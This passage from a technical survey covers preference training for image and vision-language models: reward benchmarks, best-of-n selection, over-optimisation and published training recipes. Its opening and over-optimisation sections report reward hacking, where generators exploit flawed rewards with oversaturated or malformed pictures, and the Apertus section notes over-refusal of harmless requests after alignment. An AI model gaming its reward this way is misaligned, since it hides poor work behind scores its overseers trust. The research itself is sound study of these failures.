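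The kind of damage depends on the reward. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the small version of Janus-Pro with one reward at a time. HPS led to oversaturated pictures that matched their prompts less well, and its scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Using an object detector as the reward led to plain scenes with the requested objects in the middle. Combining the two helped only partly. With every reward, the model also drew malformed things, such as duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head.

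The rewards did not reflect these faults. Hong and colleagues built 202 pairs of pictures, each with one sound and one malformed picture for the same prompt. HPS scored the sound picture higher in 53 per cent of the pairs, hardly better than chance. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, because it still recognises a bent racket as a racket.

Video generators show similar problems. In *Learning What to Trust*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained three models with GRPO and no KL penalty. With the text-to-video model Wan2.1, the trained reward rose slightly, from 2.656 to 2.671, while the overall score from VideoAlign, a separate reward model for video, fell from 0.09 to −0.54. With the image model FLUX, the trained reward rose and two other preference scores fell. With the image-to-video model Wan2.2, training failed to raise even the trained reward, which fell from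 2.67 to 2.07. The team implemented these GRPO runs itself as a baseline for its new method, so they may not show GRPO at its best.

### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

One group of remedies improves the reward. Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward, which is the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains anything malformed. They used about 200 example pictures to find a good wording for the question, without training the model. ArtifactReward gave the well-formed picture the higher score in 80 per cent of the test pairs. The table shows scores on the WISE benchmark, where the overall score depends mostly on whether the picture matches the prompt.

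| Reward used in training | Realism | Realism with ArtifactReward | Overall | Overall with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.355 | – | 0.278 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.359 | 0.380 |
| Object detector | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.329 | 0.382 |
| HPS and detector | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.379 | 0.401 |

Adding ArtifactReward raised realism by 0.10 to 0.15 in each case. Even without it, all the trained models scored above the original on this benchmark, so reward hacking had removed only part of the gain from training. ArtifactReward also lowered the HPS model's aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55, perhaps because vivid colours had been raising that score.

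*Learning What to Trust* keeps the reward unchanged but gives more weight in training to groups whose average reward exceeds an expected value, on the assumption that the reward model is more reliable there. This brought the text-matching scores of Wan2.1 and FLUX back above their starting levels. The overall VideoAlign score was still lower than before training for both video models.

Other remedies in the survey by Liu, He and Li change the training rule:

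- **GRPO-Guard** repairs the clipping. In Flow-GRPO the probability ratios drift below 1 during training, so a limit of, say, 1.2 no longer restrains the pictures that the algorithm is making more likely. The method recentres the ratios before it clips them.
- **GARDO** penalises pictures for which the reward model's score is uncertain and regularly updates the reference model, so the policy can keep improving where the reward is dependable.
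- **DiverseGRPO** sorts each group into clusters of similar pictures and adds a bonus that is larger in small clusters. If 20 of 24 pictures share one style and four share another, each of the four receives five times the bonus. Variety rose by 13 to 18 per cent at the same quality.
- **DDRL** ties the policy to real training data instead of the reference model's own outputs, by penalising it for giving low probability to common kinds of real picture. Its developers tested it with over a million GPU-hours of training and 10,000 human evaluations, far more than most of the studies in this section.

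## What tests of reward models show about ranking

Best-of-n sampling returns the output that its selector scores highest, so it can be no better than the selector. Researchers test selectors with reward-model benchmarks. Each item contains a request and two outputs, one of which people have marked as better. The reward model is right if it picks the same one, so random guessing is right about half the time. Some reward models score each output separately, while others compare the two and pick the better one. Models that compare outputs often favour whichever comes first, so testers usually vary the order.

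### The benchmarks and recent scores

For *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) collected 1,250 pairs of answers to questions about images, 749 of them on hallucination. For the hallucination pairs and the general requests, they kept only pairs that four small models had all misjudged, then checked the labels by hand. This filtering is why some scores are far below 50 per cent. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four models, scored 28.3 per cent.

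*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) covers a wider range, with 5,211 pairs on correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and questions about images. Its successor, *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), adds generated images. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: making images, editing them, mixing text with images, and reasoning about images. The MM-RLHF benchmark covers multiple-choice, long and short answers, safety and video. Its published percentages are consistent with a total of only 170 pairs, so a score of 85% has a margin of error of about five points.

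Three of the reward models in the table judge answers in different ways. *R1-Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 7 billion parameters to write out a comparison of two answers. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) trained a judge that first describes the images and then checks each answer's claims against its description. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) left Qwen3-VL-32B unchanged and added a small scoring layer, or probe, trained without human preference labels to prefer web captions to copies with planted errors.

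| Reward model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench 2 | MM-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 71.5 | 59.7 | 58.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.3 | 71.9 | – | 82.4 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 65.8 | 66.6 | – | – |
| R1-Reward, one judgement | 71.9 | 82.2 | – | – |
| R1-Reward, 15 votes | 76.5 | 83.3 | – | 86.5 |
| Probe on Qwen3-VL-32B | 72.4 | 73.3 | 59.9 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, prompted | – | – | 64.6 | – |
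| GPT-5 | – | – | 72.2 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | 76.3 | – |
| MJ1 | – | – | 77.0 | – |

People score above 90 per cent on Multimodal RewardBench 2. MJ1's lead over Gemini 3 Pro is within the margin of error, and MJ1 is ahead only on making and editing images. Newer general models have not clearly raised the top score. *RubricRM* (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 74.4 per cent for text-to-image pairs, the same as Gemini 3 Pro.

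Some of the scores on the older benchmarks are probably too high. R1-Reward's training data included RLAIF-V, VLFeedback, POVID and WildVision, and VL-RewardBench takes pairs from all four. Li, Fan and colleagues found that 326 VL-RewardBench pairs overlap with RLAIF-V. Models they fine-tuned on RLAIF-V got 80 per cent of those pairs right, compared with 60 to 64 per cent for models not trained on it. The fine-tuned models had no lead on the remaining pairs. R1-Reward's score on Multimodal RewardBench is more convincing because that benchmark has little overlap with its training data.

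A preference for short or long answers can also shift a benchmark score. Li, Fan and colleagues trained probes in the same way on Qwen3-VL models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. On the safety part of Multimodal RewardBench, the probe on the 2-billion model scored 99.8 per cent and the probe on the 8-billion model scored 18.7 per cent. The first tended to rate short answers higher and the second long ones, so this part of the benchmark measures length preference as much as safety.

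Choosing the best candidate in best-of-n is harder than these benchmarks suggest, because all the candidates come from the same model. Hu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro picked the better of two images 79.7 per cent of the time when they came from different generators, but only 70.4 per cent when they came from the same one.

Scoring outputs one at a time is harder still. *Joint Reward Modeling* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 picks the better of two edited images 73.8 per cent of the time when shown both, but only 61.9 per cent of the time when it scores each alone. Ties may be part of the reason. In *VIEScore2* (2026), GPT-5.6-terra gave both images the same score in 285 of 1,000 text-to-image pairs and was 61.4 per cent accurate, with each tie counted as half right. Comparing candidates directly avoids many of these ties, but finding the best of 16 in a knockout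 tournament takes 15 comparisons.

Several of the reward models in the image-generation experiments above do badly on images from newer generators. Hu and colleagues report accuracies of 54.0 per cent for ImageReward, 54.7 for HPSv2, 58.6 for PickScore and 59.8 for UnifiedReward. They suggest that these models learned from images by older generators. The models can still be useful selectors, as the best-of-4 results on Janus-Pro showed. UnifiedReward, the most accurate of the four in Hu and colleagues' test, was also the best selector on Janus-Pro.

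### Repeated judgements

R1-Reward writes out a comparison before naming the better answer, and its training reward depends mainly on whether its choice matches the human one. In early versions, the written reasoning sometimes favoured one answer but the model chose the other, so Zhang, Lu and colleagues added a bonus for correct choices that matched the reasoning, as judged by a second model. Standardising advantages can also destabilise training. If 255 of 256 judgements in a batch are right, the wrong one gets an advantage of about −16. The researchers therefore ignored advantages more than three standard deviations from the mean.

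Because the written comparison varies from one attempt to the next, a developer can ask for several judgements and take a majority vote. With 15 votes, R1-Reward's accuracy rose by 4.5 points on VL-RewardBench and by 1.1 on Multimodal RewardBench. About half of the VL-RewardBench gain came from reasoning pairs, where accuracy rose from 64.8 to 73.7 per cent. Accuracy on hallucination pairs rose by only about three points, but there are more than twice as many of them. On the MM-RLHF benchmark, going from five votes to 15 raised the score from 85.3 to 86.5, a difference of two pairs.

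If the 15 judgements had been independent, each with a 71.9 per cent chance of being right on every pair, the majority would have been right 96.5 per cent of the time. It was right only 76.5 per cent of the time, which means that R1-Reward mostly repeats its mistakes. At least one of the 15 judgements was right for almost every pair, which Zhang, Lu and colleagues take as a sign of untapped potential. Random guessing would produce the same result, since 15 guesses between two answers would all be wrong only once in about 33,000 tries.

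Other judges gain less from voting. Hu and colleagues found that nine votes added about one point for GPT and Gemini models and nothing for Qwen3-VL. Li, Wei and colleagues found that voting can make small models worse. Voting also takes a lot of computation, because a knockout between eight candidates with 15 votes per comparison requires 105 judgements.

### Tasks on which ranking helps

Benchmark pairs test one decision at a time, whereas *VILBENCH* (Tu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested selectors in best-of-n itself. GPT-4o wrote up to 16 solutions to each question, and seven models, including GPT-4o, were each tested as the selector. Each model rated every step of a solution from 1 to 5. The outcome score was the rating of the last step, and the process score was the average rating over all steps.

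The five tasks covered mathematics, expert knowledge, general visual questions and everyday photographs. On MathVerse, a mathematics test, nearly every selector improved on a single answer with as few as two candidates. On RealWorldQA, which uses everyday photographs, only four of the seven did, even with 16 candidates.

The difference also appeared within MathVerse. Selecting solutions by outcome score raised accuracy from 58.9 to 62.2 per cent on problems where the text carried most of the information, but lowered it from 51.0 to 49.0 per cent on problems that depended mostly on the image. Process scores gave almost the same results. A selector that misreads a diagram can choose a well-argued solution based on the same misreading.

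Li, Wei and colleagues also conclude that judges fail more at perception than at reasoning. They report error rates above 67 per cent for object existence and recognition, compared with 41.8 per cent for reasoning. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because they kept only hallucination pairs that small models misjudged and did not filter the reasoning pairs this way. The MathVerse result doesn't have this problem.

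Stronger models were not always better selectors. A model's own accuracy predicted fairly well how it would do when selecting by outcome score, but hardly predicted how it would do with process scores. GPT-4o was the best of the seven models at answering questions but selected poorly with both kinds of score. Tu and colleagues suggest that it rates answers too generously. It was also judging its own solutions, so it may have missed the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

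Neither kind of score was consistently better. Outcome scores led by an average of 0.3 points on four tasks, and process scores led by 1.7 points on RealWorldQA. The team then built a 600-question benchmark, also called ViLBench, by selecting questions on which process scores did better. Process scores led on this benchmark by an average of 1.4 points.

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a text-only study of 14 subjects, found that the most reliable selectors wrote out a check of the whole answer and gave a single verdict. Step-by-step scoring got worse as solutions grew longer. If a judge has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right about each step, it has a 60 per cent chance of being right about every step in a ten-step solution and a 36 per cent chance in a 20-step solution. Ong and colleagues likewise found that scoring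 whole solutions works best for visual reasoning.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict gains from best-of-n?

In two of the benchmark papers, judges that were more accurate on the benchmark also tended to be better at selecting the best of several outputs. Li, Wei and colleagues found a correlation above 0.9 between a judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench and its score as a selector on MMMU-Pro, a test of expert knowledge. Hu and colleagues used seven judges to choose among eight outputs, on four tasks with two generators each. The correlation between benchmark accuracy and performance as a selector was above 0.8 for all eight combinations of task and generator. With GPT-5 as the selector, GPT-4o's accuracy on EMMA, a visual reasoning test, rose from 32 to 45 per cent.

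With only seven judges, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.97, although the same pattern appeared in eight cases, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Such a correlation can also come mostly from the difference between weak and strong judges, so it is little help in choosing between two judges with similar scores.

Li, Fan and colleagues tested that harder case in October 2026 and found that benchmark rank did not predict the gain from best-of-16. Two of their probes, with VL-RewardBench scores of 66.9 and 68.2, picked captions with about as many hallucinations as the generator's single most likely caption. A third, trained on the generators' own right and wrong outputs, scored only 61.5 on the benchmark but cut the share of captions with an invented object by 5.1 percentage points.

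The comparison favours the third probe somewhat, because CHAIR both labelled its caption pairs and scored the test, and the paper does not check whether the chosen captions left out more detail. Another result in the paper avoids this problem. On hard visual questions that the generator often got wrong with confidence, all the probes tested beat a majority vote, but the probe that scored 66.9 on the benchmark beat the one that scored 68.2 by 3.6 points.

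### A selector that favours long descriptions

A small example shows how pair accuracy and best-of-n results can come apart. Suppose a selector takes off one point for each error in a description but adds half a point for each sentence. The model writes four kinds of description:

| Description | Share of outputs | Selector's score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 sentences, 2 errors | 50% | 0 |
| 10 sentences, 4 errors | 15% | 1 |
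| 4 sentences, no errors | 30% | 2 |
| 10 sentences, 2 errors | 5% | 3 |

The formula for best-of-n from the theory section gives the average result for each number of samples:

| Samples (n) | Selector's score | Errors | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.70 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 1.94 | 0.96 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 2.30 | 0.79 | 6.2 |
| 16 | 2.56 | 1.12 | 7.4 |
| 64 | 2.96 | 1.92 | 9.8 |

As $n$ grows, the selector's score keeps rising, while the number of errors falls and then rises again. With 64 samples, the chosen description has more errors on average than one taken at random. This happens only because the bias is large enough to rank a flawed description first. If the bonus were less than a third of a point per sentence, the short description without errors would score highest, and increasing $n$ would only reduce errors.

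When the same selector compares random pairs of these descriptions, excluding pairs with equal numbers of errors, it picks the one with fewer errors 69 per cent of the time, a respectable score on the benchmarks above. Most of its mistakes come from preferring the long description with four errors to the short one with two. These do little harm in best-of-n because neither description is likely to be selected. The harmful mistake, preferring the long description with two errors to the short one with none, occurs in only 5 per cent of the pairs.

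A selector that corrected only the harmful mistake would rank 74 per cent of pairs correctly, and best-of-16 would leave an average of 0.01 errors. One that corrected only the other mistake would rank 95 per cent correctly but leave 1.12 errors, no better than before. Best-of-n depends on how a selector orders the few highest-scoring outputs, while pair accuracy gives equal weight to every comparison.

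### Over-optimisation under all three methods

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this rise and fall in text-only models. Human labels for every test would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained and checked smaller proxy reward models on its labels for about 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised a policy against each proxy with best-of-n or PPO. The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

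With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-n}} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $a$ reflects the early gain and $b$ the growing effect of the proxy's errors, and each method has its own values. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$. If $a$ were 1 and $b$ were 0.2, the peak would be at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples, and 16 samples would already give almost four fifths of the peak gain. Practical values of $n$ for a service may therefore be well below the peak, unless the selector is as badly biased as the one in the example.

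The reinforcement learning curve bends more gently than the best-of-n curve because its formula contains a logarithm, which grows slowly. This does not make reinforcement learning safer, because PPO moved further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same improvement. Larger proxy reward models and more labels raised the peak gold score for both methods. In those experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, and its effect was much like that of stopping training early.

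Tu and colleagues' results may include a multimodal example of selection getting worse with more candidates. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the selector on the 600 ViLBench questions, average accuracy was 29.0 per cent with two candidates, 30.8 with four, 29.0 with eight and 26.7 with 16. The drop from four to eight may be an artefact, because OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the generators, supplied only four candidates per question, but this does not explain the drop from eight to 16. A selector the team trained on step-by-step ratings stayed level, at 31.0 per cent with eight candidates and 31.3 with 16.

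DPO over-optimises too, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. In 2024 Rafailov and colleagues trained text models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses with KL constraints of different strengths. As the models moved away from their starting point, their win rates, judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. In some runs the decline began during the first pass through the data. The likely cause is the coverage problem described earlier.

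Benchmarks of fixed pairs cannot detect this kind of failure, because training changes which outputs the reward model has to rank. Suppose reinforcement learning reaches its optimum against the biased selector above, with a KL weight of 0.5. The long descriptions with two errors then rise from 5 to 53 per cent of the policy's output. The selector is right on only 13 per cent of pairs drawn from this new policy, although it would still score 69 per cent on a benchmark built from the original model's descriptions.

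Accuracy on fixed pairs can still indicate how well a reward model works in training. Yang and colleagues trained four versions of one reward model and used each to train an image editor with Flow-GRPO. The versions scored 59.2, 65.2, 67.1 and 69.3 per cent on the editing pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2, and the editor's gains on GEdit-Bench, an editing test, followed the same order (0.49, 0.82, 0.89 and 1.00 points). The order did not hold across different kinds of reward model. GPT-4.1 scored lower than all four versions on the same pairs (53.5 per cent), but training with it produced a larger gain on a second editing test than training with either of the two weakest versions.

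Li, Fan and colleagues recommend testing a reward model on how well it picks the best among samples from the developer's own policy. A developer using DPO or reinforcement learning would have to repeat that test with new human labels as the policy changes.

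## What published training recipes use

Most of the experiments so far compare one method with another. Developers who release a model usually combine several methods, and many describe the order in their technical reports.

### Apertus 1.5: reinforcement learning, then DPO

Apertus 1.5, from October 2026, consists of two open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They take in text, images and audio and produce text. A mostly Swiss group led by ETH Zürich, EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS developed the models and published them along with the data and many trial runs. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the recipe.

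After supervised training on all three kinds of data, the team used reinforcement learning. Programs computed the rewards by checking answers, running code or testing whether a response met stated constraints. Of the 349,300 prompts, 50,000 were visual tasks and none used audio. The policy wrote eight answers per prompt, and the algorithm compared each answer's reward with the average reward of the other seven, as RLOO does.

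The team then used DPO to improve qualities that a program cannot easily check, such as helpfulness and honesty. This stage used only text, so neither model had preference training on images or audio. For the 8B model, the team used only online DPO. At each step, the policy generated 12 answers to each of 256 prompts, and Qwen3.6-27B, a language model from another developer, rated their helpfulness from 1 to 5. The highest- and lowest-rated answers to each prompt formed a preference pair.

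The 70B model went through a round of offline DPO, then online DPO with eight answers per prompt. For the offline pairs, 24 other models answered the prompts and a larger judge model picked the best and worst answers. These pairs were very uneven. One 1.7B model wrote 38 per cent of the rejected answers, and 97 per cent of rejected answers scored below 2 out of 5.

The offline round was a response to a side effect of reinforcement learning, which had shortened the 70B model's chat answers from 367 to 253 tokens on average. Online DPO did not lengthen them again. The likely reason is that it can choose only among answers the policy writes, so if all eight are short, the chosen one is short too. Stored pairs can contain longer answers from other models. The team compared the options, starting from the 70B model after reinforcement learning:

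| Training | Overall average | Chat | Instruction following | Answer length (tokens) | Degenerate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 19.5 | 88.5 | 253 | 10.6% |
| Online DPO | 55.5 | 24.2 | 88.5 | 231 | 2.2% |
| Offline DPO | 56.1 | 39.5 | 84.1 | 501 | 10.6% |
| Both kinds of pair mixed | 55.6 | 24.4 | 88.6 | 242 | 1.1% |

Offline DPO had the highest average because of its chat score, which was given by a language-model judge that may partly reward length. Offline DPO did not reduce degenerate answers, in which the text breaks down, but online DPO removed most of them, which is a good reason to use both.

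However, the test put online DPO at a disadvantage by using the 8B model's learning rate and $\beta$. In an earlier trial on a 70B model, those settings had shortened answers from 280 to 160 tokens and lowered the coding score from 60.5 to 44.3. A lower learning rate with a larger $\beta$ had avoided most of the shortening and all of the loss in coding. The settings may therefore have shortened the answers as much as online training did. The final recipe halved the learning rate.

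The options gave closer results for the 8B model. On an intermediate version, the average rose from 51.4 to 54.0 with offline DPO, 54.6 with online DPO, 55.4 with the two in sequence and 55.5 with the mixture. On the final versions, online DPO matched the mixture, and Xu, Turki and colleagues chose online DPO because it was simpler.

In some of the 8B trials, a software error caused the "online" answers to come from the starting model throughout training instead of the current policy. Training still raised the average by 4.4 points, compared with 3.7 for offline DPO on other models' answers. Part of online DPO's advantage may therefore come from using the model's own answers, even when an earlier version of it wrote them. This is weak evidence because the judge and the exact form of the DPO loss also differed.

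The team tracked the released models through each stage on 37 development benchmarks, which it consulted while tuning the recipe, and on six held-out benchmarks, which it did not:

| Stage | 8B, development | 8B, held-out | 70B, development | 70B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 47.3 | 48.2 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| + Reinforcement learning | 49.3 | 50.2 | 55.3 | 55.7 |
| + DPO | 54.8 | 52.6 | 61.2 | 56.4 |

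DPO raised the two models' scores by 5.5 and 5.9 points on the development benchmarks but by only 2.4 and 0.7 on the held-out ones. Reinforcement learning's gains were about the same on both sets of benchmarks. Tuning may explain some of the gap in DPO's gains, but the held-out benchmarks also leave out chat, tool use and safety, where DPO helped most. On AlpacaEval, a chat test, DPO took the 70B model from 25.9 to 59.4. The alignment stages also made both models more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. These are all text benchmarks, so they do not show whether text-only DPO changed how the models describe images.

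### Other models that take in images

Alibaba's Qwen team uses reinforcement learning for both reasoning and general abilities, whereas Apertus uses a different method for each. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) outlines supervised training, then distillation from a stronger model into weaker ones, and finally separate reinforcement learning for the two purposes. The reinforcement learning tasks include mathematics, reading text in images, locating objects and following instructions. The outline has no DPO stage, while InternVL3.5 uses offline preference training before its online stage.

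Smaller projects often choose a training method that existing data make easy to use. *HEED* (2026), a study of how to distil vision-language models, finishes training with one pass of standard DPO over about 150,000 pairs from public datasets. Nine tenths of the pairs are multimodal. MMPR supplies 100,000 pairs, and the other sources include VLFeedback and RLHF-V. This stage trains small added matrices instead of the whole model.

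The training recipe in *LoopVL* (2026) ends with a brief stage of reinforcement learning on a public set of visual tasks. This stage used 6 million tokens, compared with 16.8 billion for supervised training. The 6 million figure probably excludes the answers the model generated during training, so the gap in compute would be smaller than the gap in tokens.

### Image generators: from mostly DPO to GRPO

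In 2025, two Chinese developers used DPO before online training for their image generators. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes supervised training, then DPO, then GRPO on a smaller scale. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), from Meituan, describes large-scale DPO followed by a small amount of online training. Both developers say they chose this order because DPO on stored pairs takes less compute to scale up.

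LongCat-Image's reward models scored pictures on distortion, artificial look, human preference and text accuracy. For the online step, the team used GRPO and its own method, monolithic policy optimisation (MPO), which is unrelated to InternVL3's preference loss of the same abbreviation. Monolithic policy optimisation does not compare pictures within a group, so training does not have to wait for a whole group to finish.

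Qwen-Image's GenEval score rose from 0.87 to 0.91 after training with both DPO and GRPO, with the largest gain in position (0.76 to 0.87). The published scores do not separate the effects of the two methods.

Less than a year later, the same developer's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) no longer describes a DPO stage, and training goes straight from supervised learning to GRPO. The developer also uses GRPO to train a separate language model that rewrites users' prompts, with rewards based on the pictures that a frozen generator makes from the rewritten prompts. The change fits the earlier evidence that GRPO does better in long runs with large groups, but the report contains no comparison with DPO. *Lens* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning, with rewards based on written criteria, although it describes DPO-style methods as simpler and more stable than online reinforcement learning.

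Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, give a fuller account of the GRPO stage. They trained one policy to generate pictures and another to edit them. For generation, three fine-tuned vision-language models scored how well a picture matched the prompt, its visual quality and, for portraits, the realism of faces and bodies. For editing, one model scored whether the edit followed the instruction and another whether a face still looked like the same person. The advantage of picture $i$ combines the scores:

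$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{R_k(y_i) - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $R_k$ is one reward model, $w_k$ its weight, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ the mean and standard deviation of its scores within the group. If one reward ran from 1 to 5 and another from 0 to 1, adding the raw scores would let the first dominate. Standardising each reward separately prevents this.

Several choices came from failed trials:

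- **Denoising steps.** Training on all 40 steps led to reward hacking within a few iterations. The team trained on a subset instead, mostly early steps.
- **Guidance.** Image models usually strengthen the influence of the prompt by comparing predictions made with and without it. With this guidance in both sampling and the training loss, the pictures collapsed. Without it in either, the reward rose but the model forgot artistic styles and famous faces. Guidance in sampling alone worked.
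- **Reward labels.** A reward model trained on people's scores from 1 to 5 led to better-looking pictures than one trained on pairs. The evidence is a few example pictures, and the annotators' instructions differed too: for pairs, a match with the prompt came before visual quality.

The team then merged the two policies by on-policy distillation. A single student model generates pictures, and at every step it learns to copy the prediction of the policy trained for that task. This stage needs no reward model. The merged model looked better than one trained on both tasks at once, but this comparison is again based on examples.

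The strongest evidence for the whole recipe comes from people who chose between pictures without knowing which models made them. The model's Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, rose by 78 points for generation and 93 for editing. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer the trained model to the original in about 61 per cent of direct comparisons for generation and 63 per cent for editing.

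### Ranking for training and ranking for every request

| Model | Stages after supervised training | Source of feedback | Outputs it learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Reinforcement learning, online DPO, short self-distillation | Checking programs, then a language-model judge | Fresh answers; for DPO, the best and worst of 12 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Reinforcement learning, offline DPO, online DPO | Checking programs, then language-model judges | Fresh answers; best and worst from 24 other models; best and worst of 8 fresh answers |
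| Qwen3-VL | Distillation, reinforcement learning | A stronger model, then rewards on reasoning and general tasks | Fresh answers in the last stage |
| HEED | DPO | Labels in public datasets | Stored pairs |
| LoopVL | Reinforcement learning | Rewards on public visual tasks | Fresh answers |
| Qwen-Image | DPO, GRPO | Preference pairs, then a reward model | Stored pairs, then groups of fresh pictures |
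| LongCat-Image | DPO, then GRPO or its own MPO | Four kinds of reward model | Stored pairs, then fresh pictures |
| Qwen-Image-2.0-RL | GRPO, on-policy distillation | Several reward models, then the trained policies | Groups of fresh pictures |

Many of these stages rank outputs during training, but none ranks them when the model answers a user. Apertus's online DPO starts with 12 answers and a judge, as best-of-12 sampling does, but the trained model gives users a single answer, without a judge.

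During online DPO, the 8B model wrote 12 answers to each of 242,688 prompts, or about 2.9 million in all. Best-of-12 sampling needs 11 extra answers per request, so its extra answers would reach that total after about 265,000 requests. Matching DPO's total compute would take more requests, because DPO also uses compute to update the model.

Developers can also use scored samples to select prompts, as the InternVL3.5 team did. The Qwen-Image-2.0-RL team had the original model generate several images for each candidate prompt and kept only prompts with a wide enough gap between the highest and lowest rewards.

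### How much a recipe can prove

A published recipe is good evidence that its combination of methods works on a large model with real data, which small experiments cannot show. It is much weaker evidence that the combination is the best, because developers also choose methods because they are cheap, convenient or familiar.

The Apertus team published enough detail to show how much chance and practical limits can affect a training recipe. The team left tool-use tasks out of reinforcement learning because the tool servers were too slow, and it stopped the 8B run while scores were still rising. It also dropped the last stage of the 8B recipe from the 70B model because that stage seemed to damage mathematics performance, but found after the release that an inconsistent software setting was the cause. Someone who saw only the list of stages might conclude that this kind of training does not suit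 large models. Few developers publish such details, and their reports may leave out methods that failed because of a mistake.

The most capable models are the least documented. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen-Image-2.0's score on Qwen-Image-Bench from 55.2 to 57.8, while OpenAI's closed model GPT Image 2 scored 64.7. *Visual Generation in the New Era* titles its section on how closed models work "A Speculative Reading".

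The use of best-of-n sampling is especially easy to miss because a company can add it to a service after training, without including it in the training recipe.
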